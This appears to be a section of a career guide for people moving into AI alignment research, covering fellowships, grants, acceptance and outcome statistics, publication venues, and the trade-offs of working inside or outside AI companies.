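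Several winners applied expertise they already had. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a network will learn. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information. A professor can therefore base a proposal on existing methods, but still has to explain how the work would make AI systems safer. UK AISI helped shortlisted applicants improve that explanation.

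UK AISI had promised another funding round for summer 2026, but according to its *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also funds academic safety research directly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds research and career changes. Thinking Machines Lab offers compute credits, which are most useful to researchers whose universities already pay the salaries. Each funder has its own timetable, so applicants should check that a call is open before drafting anything.

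MATS, a nonprofit best known for its fellowship, now also runs a residency for up to 30 people a year. Residents pursue their own research and spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The post is full-time, but MATS considers part-time arrangements for academics on sabbatical. One of the residency's three tracks, described in MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, is for experienced people changing direction, including professors, postdocs and researchers who have worked on AI capabilities. It begins with a week of orientation in AI safety and later offers help finding a job.

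The Anthropic Residency is shorter, lasting six weeks to six months. Larkin describes it as a paid research placement for established technical leaders, so it might suit a laboratory head who can't leave for a year. Its deadline was 22 November.

### Doctoral students

Doctoral students are close to the usual profile for a full-time fellowship. The LessWrong roadmap estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or the equivalent. Students more often lack a referee whom alignment researchers know and evidence that they can choose a useful alignment question.

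Students can get both through SPAR without leaving a degree. It is an unpaid, part-time online programme in which small teams work with a senior researcher, usually for about three months. Students also find out whether they like working on someone else's research agenda, which they can't learn from a solo project. AI Safety Camp is similar, but applications closed on 29 November. One round may not produce a publishable result, and according to the roadmap, many people will probably need several.

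The MATS fellowship is the best-known full-time option. Applicants first spend an hour or two on a general form. Those who pass go through reference checks and then, depending on the mentors they choose, coding tests, work tests and interviews. Fellows usually choose a project with their mentor in the first few weeks and present a poster at the end. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply get it. Anyone planning to return to a degree should discuss the extension with their supervisor early, because it can last much longer than the fellowship.

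The choice of programme may depend on dates and, for international students, visa support. The MATS winter cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April, during term at most universities. The next LASR Labs cohort, in which small teams take one project from the first idea to publication, runs from June to September. MATS supports J-1 visas, and Astra helps fellows with the visa process. Anthropic stated in its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts that it couldn't sponsor fellows, who needed their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

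### Researchers in industry

People who train large models professionally already have the experimental skills that alignment teams hire for, but they can find those skills hard to prove when their best work is confidential. The MATS Residency lets referees vouch for an applicant's contribution to work that isn't public, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*. Applicants also submit a research plan and a work sample, but they don't need a doctorate or a background in AI safety.

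The easiest way to try alignment work is to do a small project on an open-weight model in the evenings. Before starting, the researcher should check who would own the result under their employment contract and whether the employer would let them publish it. BlueDot, which runs introductory safety courses, also offers a 30-hour online project sprint for people who want a deadline and some structure.

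For researchers ready to leave their current work, the Anthropic Fellows Program is one of the better-paid fellowships. Its stipend is about 2.6 times that of MATS, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Fellows choose from project ideas presented by mentors, then shape the project with them. Applicants go through an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion.

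Some fellowships under Anthropic's name are not about alignment, so the track descriptions are worth reading carefully. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning beside those in safety and security. Anthropic also offers a separate fellowship for scientists with doctorates, whose first cohort built tests and datasets that now inform Claude's training. Much of that work is about making Claude better at science. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, the fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with roughly $65,000 for a safety fellow. A parallel fellowship for philosophers, economists and lawyers is closer to alignment, since it concerns problems with no single checkable answer. Applications for both closed on 28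 October.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship was open to practitioners. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship's priority areas include robustness and the oversight of agents. The Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, doesn't require experience in AI safety. The current cohort of its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* runs until February 2027.

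A researcher who would rather not depend on a fellowship can apply to Coefficient Giving or BlueDot for a career transition grant. The roadmap estimates that a full transition takes several months if all goes well and a year or more in the median case, so a three-month grant may run out before the transition is complete.

### Software engineers

Engineers can already write reliable code and run infrastructure, work that takes up much of the time in empirical research. They usually lack practice designing experiments and noticing when a result has a more mundane explanation. Some have also never worked with a transformer's internals.

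ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches deep learning, transformers and interpretability through programming exercises, addresses that last gap. Many fellowship mentors assume that their applicants know this material. ARENA applicants need Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. The full curriculum is public, so an engineer can try a chapter before applying. People who already train transformers can probably skip most of it.

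ARENA teaches less about research judgement. To develop it, an engineer could enter one of the three-day online hackathons run by Apart, a research organization, and then join a SPAR team. Engineers can also apply directly to the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose main technical requirement is strong Python. Anthropic says it doesn't require machine learning experience and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Others can apply for engineering jobs on alignment teams, where they would learn the research from colleagues while earning a normal salary.

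### What acceptance and outcome figures show

The selective programmes reject nearly all applicants. The roadmap puts MATS's acceptance rate at about 5% for summer 2026, and reports that Anthropic took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, or less than 1.6%. SPAR accepted about 20% of people who applied to three to five of its projects. These rates are averages over very mixed pools, and someone with a strong publication record presumably has better odds. A person with a 5% chance at each of five programmes would have a 23% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent, but they aren't, because every programme sees the same CV and references.

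The programmes also report that most of their alumni go on to work in the field. MATS counted 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 as working in AI safety or security, and its newer figure, for those who graduated before 2026, is 75%. The drop doesn't show that people have left the field, because the second group includes newer graduates, who have had less time to find jobs. Constellation reports a figure of over 80% for the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship*.

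Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. In an older advertisement, it said that over 40% had received an offer. Part of the difference may be people who turned the offer down.

None of these percentages measures what a programme adds. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if a person would work in safety after attending and 0 if not, and let $Y_0$ be the same for that person if the programme had rejected them. MATS reports the average of $Y_1$ among its fellows. Its effect on their careers is

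$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{accepted}]$$

and nobody can observe $Y_0$ for someone who attended. Suppose 75 of 100 fellows now work in safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 15 percentage points. If only 20 would have, it added 55. The published figure is the same in both cases.

$Y_0$ may well be high, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 20 picks people who are already able and keen to work in the field. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would therefore exaggerate the benefit. A better study would compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed, or draw lots among borderline candidates and follow up both groups. The MATS Residency asks applicants what they would do if it turned them down. Their answers would give some evidence about $Y_0$, especially if someone later checked what the rejected applicants did.

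Applicants can benefit from talking to a prospective mentor's former fellows, who can say how often the mentor met them, what they finished, and whether they got their current jobs through the programme.

### Where researchers publish

Alignment papers appear at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ICLR has listed alignment among its subject areas, and AAAI, a broader AI conference, has run a special track on it. Work on attacks and defences also fits SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims, so it is a sensible place to submit a careful replication or a negative result.

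Most of the big conferences also host workshops, often including some on safety or interpretability. Workshops accept less finished work and are a good place to get comments on a first project. Many let researchers submit a fuller version to a conference later. However, a workshop paper counts for less in applications than a conference paper. The roadmap ranks a paper at a top conference well above one at a lesser venue, and ranks preprints and LessWrong posts below both.

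That ranking measures value to a career, not usefulness to other researchers. Conference review takes months, and the models in the paper may be out of date by then, which helps explain why so much alignment work appears on forums and company blogs instead. A newcomer can serve both purposes by releasing a preprint, writing a short post that states the main result and its weaknesses, and then submitting the paper. Readers of the post may find a mistake before the reviewers do. Academics who need formal publications for promotion should check the conference's anonymity rules before posting anything.

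### Working inside a company or outside one

The main argument for joining an AI company is that its researchers can test methods on unreleased models, production training runs and real conversations. OpenAI's simulated deployments needed recent ChatGPT traffic, and Anthropic needed its production training system to try a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. Good results can also reach users quickly. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks using only a handful of observed attacks, and Anthropic calls this work a key component of its models' safeguards.

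The company can also keep a result private, release a model over its researchers' objections, or close their team. In April 2026, hours before OpenAI publicized its safety fellowship, *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Employees who hold shares also have a financial reason to think well of their employer, even if nobody pressures them.

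Company fellows get less access than employees. OpenAI's fellows receive API credits but can't use its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs. Fellows do get regular advice from people who know the internal systems, but they have little say over products. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, notes that such fellows generally have an advisory role, and that OpenAI didn't explain how their findings would affect its decisions.

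Researchers at universities have more freedom to choose their questions and publish unwelcome results, but they have less compute and, for work on model internals, depend on open-weight models. Companies also fund some academic research, so its independence isn't complete. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. UK AISI ran the selection, which limits the companies' influence over the choice of projects, but a professor who hopes for further grants may still hesitate to criticize a funder.

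Government work falls somewhere between the two. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and its priority access to leading models lets its researchers examine systems that most academics can't, without working for the developer. That access depends partly on the companies' cooperation, and a new government could change the institute's priorities. Independent nonprofits such as METR also depend partly on companies for access, and they have to raise money as well.

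Whether to join a company should depend on the research question. A researcher who wants to know why reward hacking spreads during production training has a strong reason to join one, but should ask before accepting whether they could publish unfavourable results. Checking a company's safety claims is better done from outside, even with less access, because readers have more reason to trust a favourable finding from someone who was free to publish an unfavourable one.
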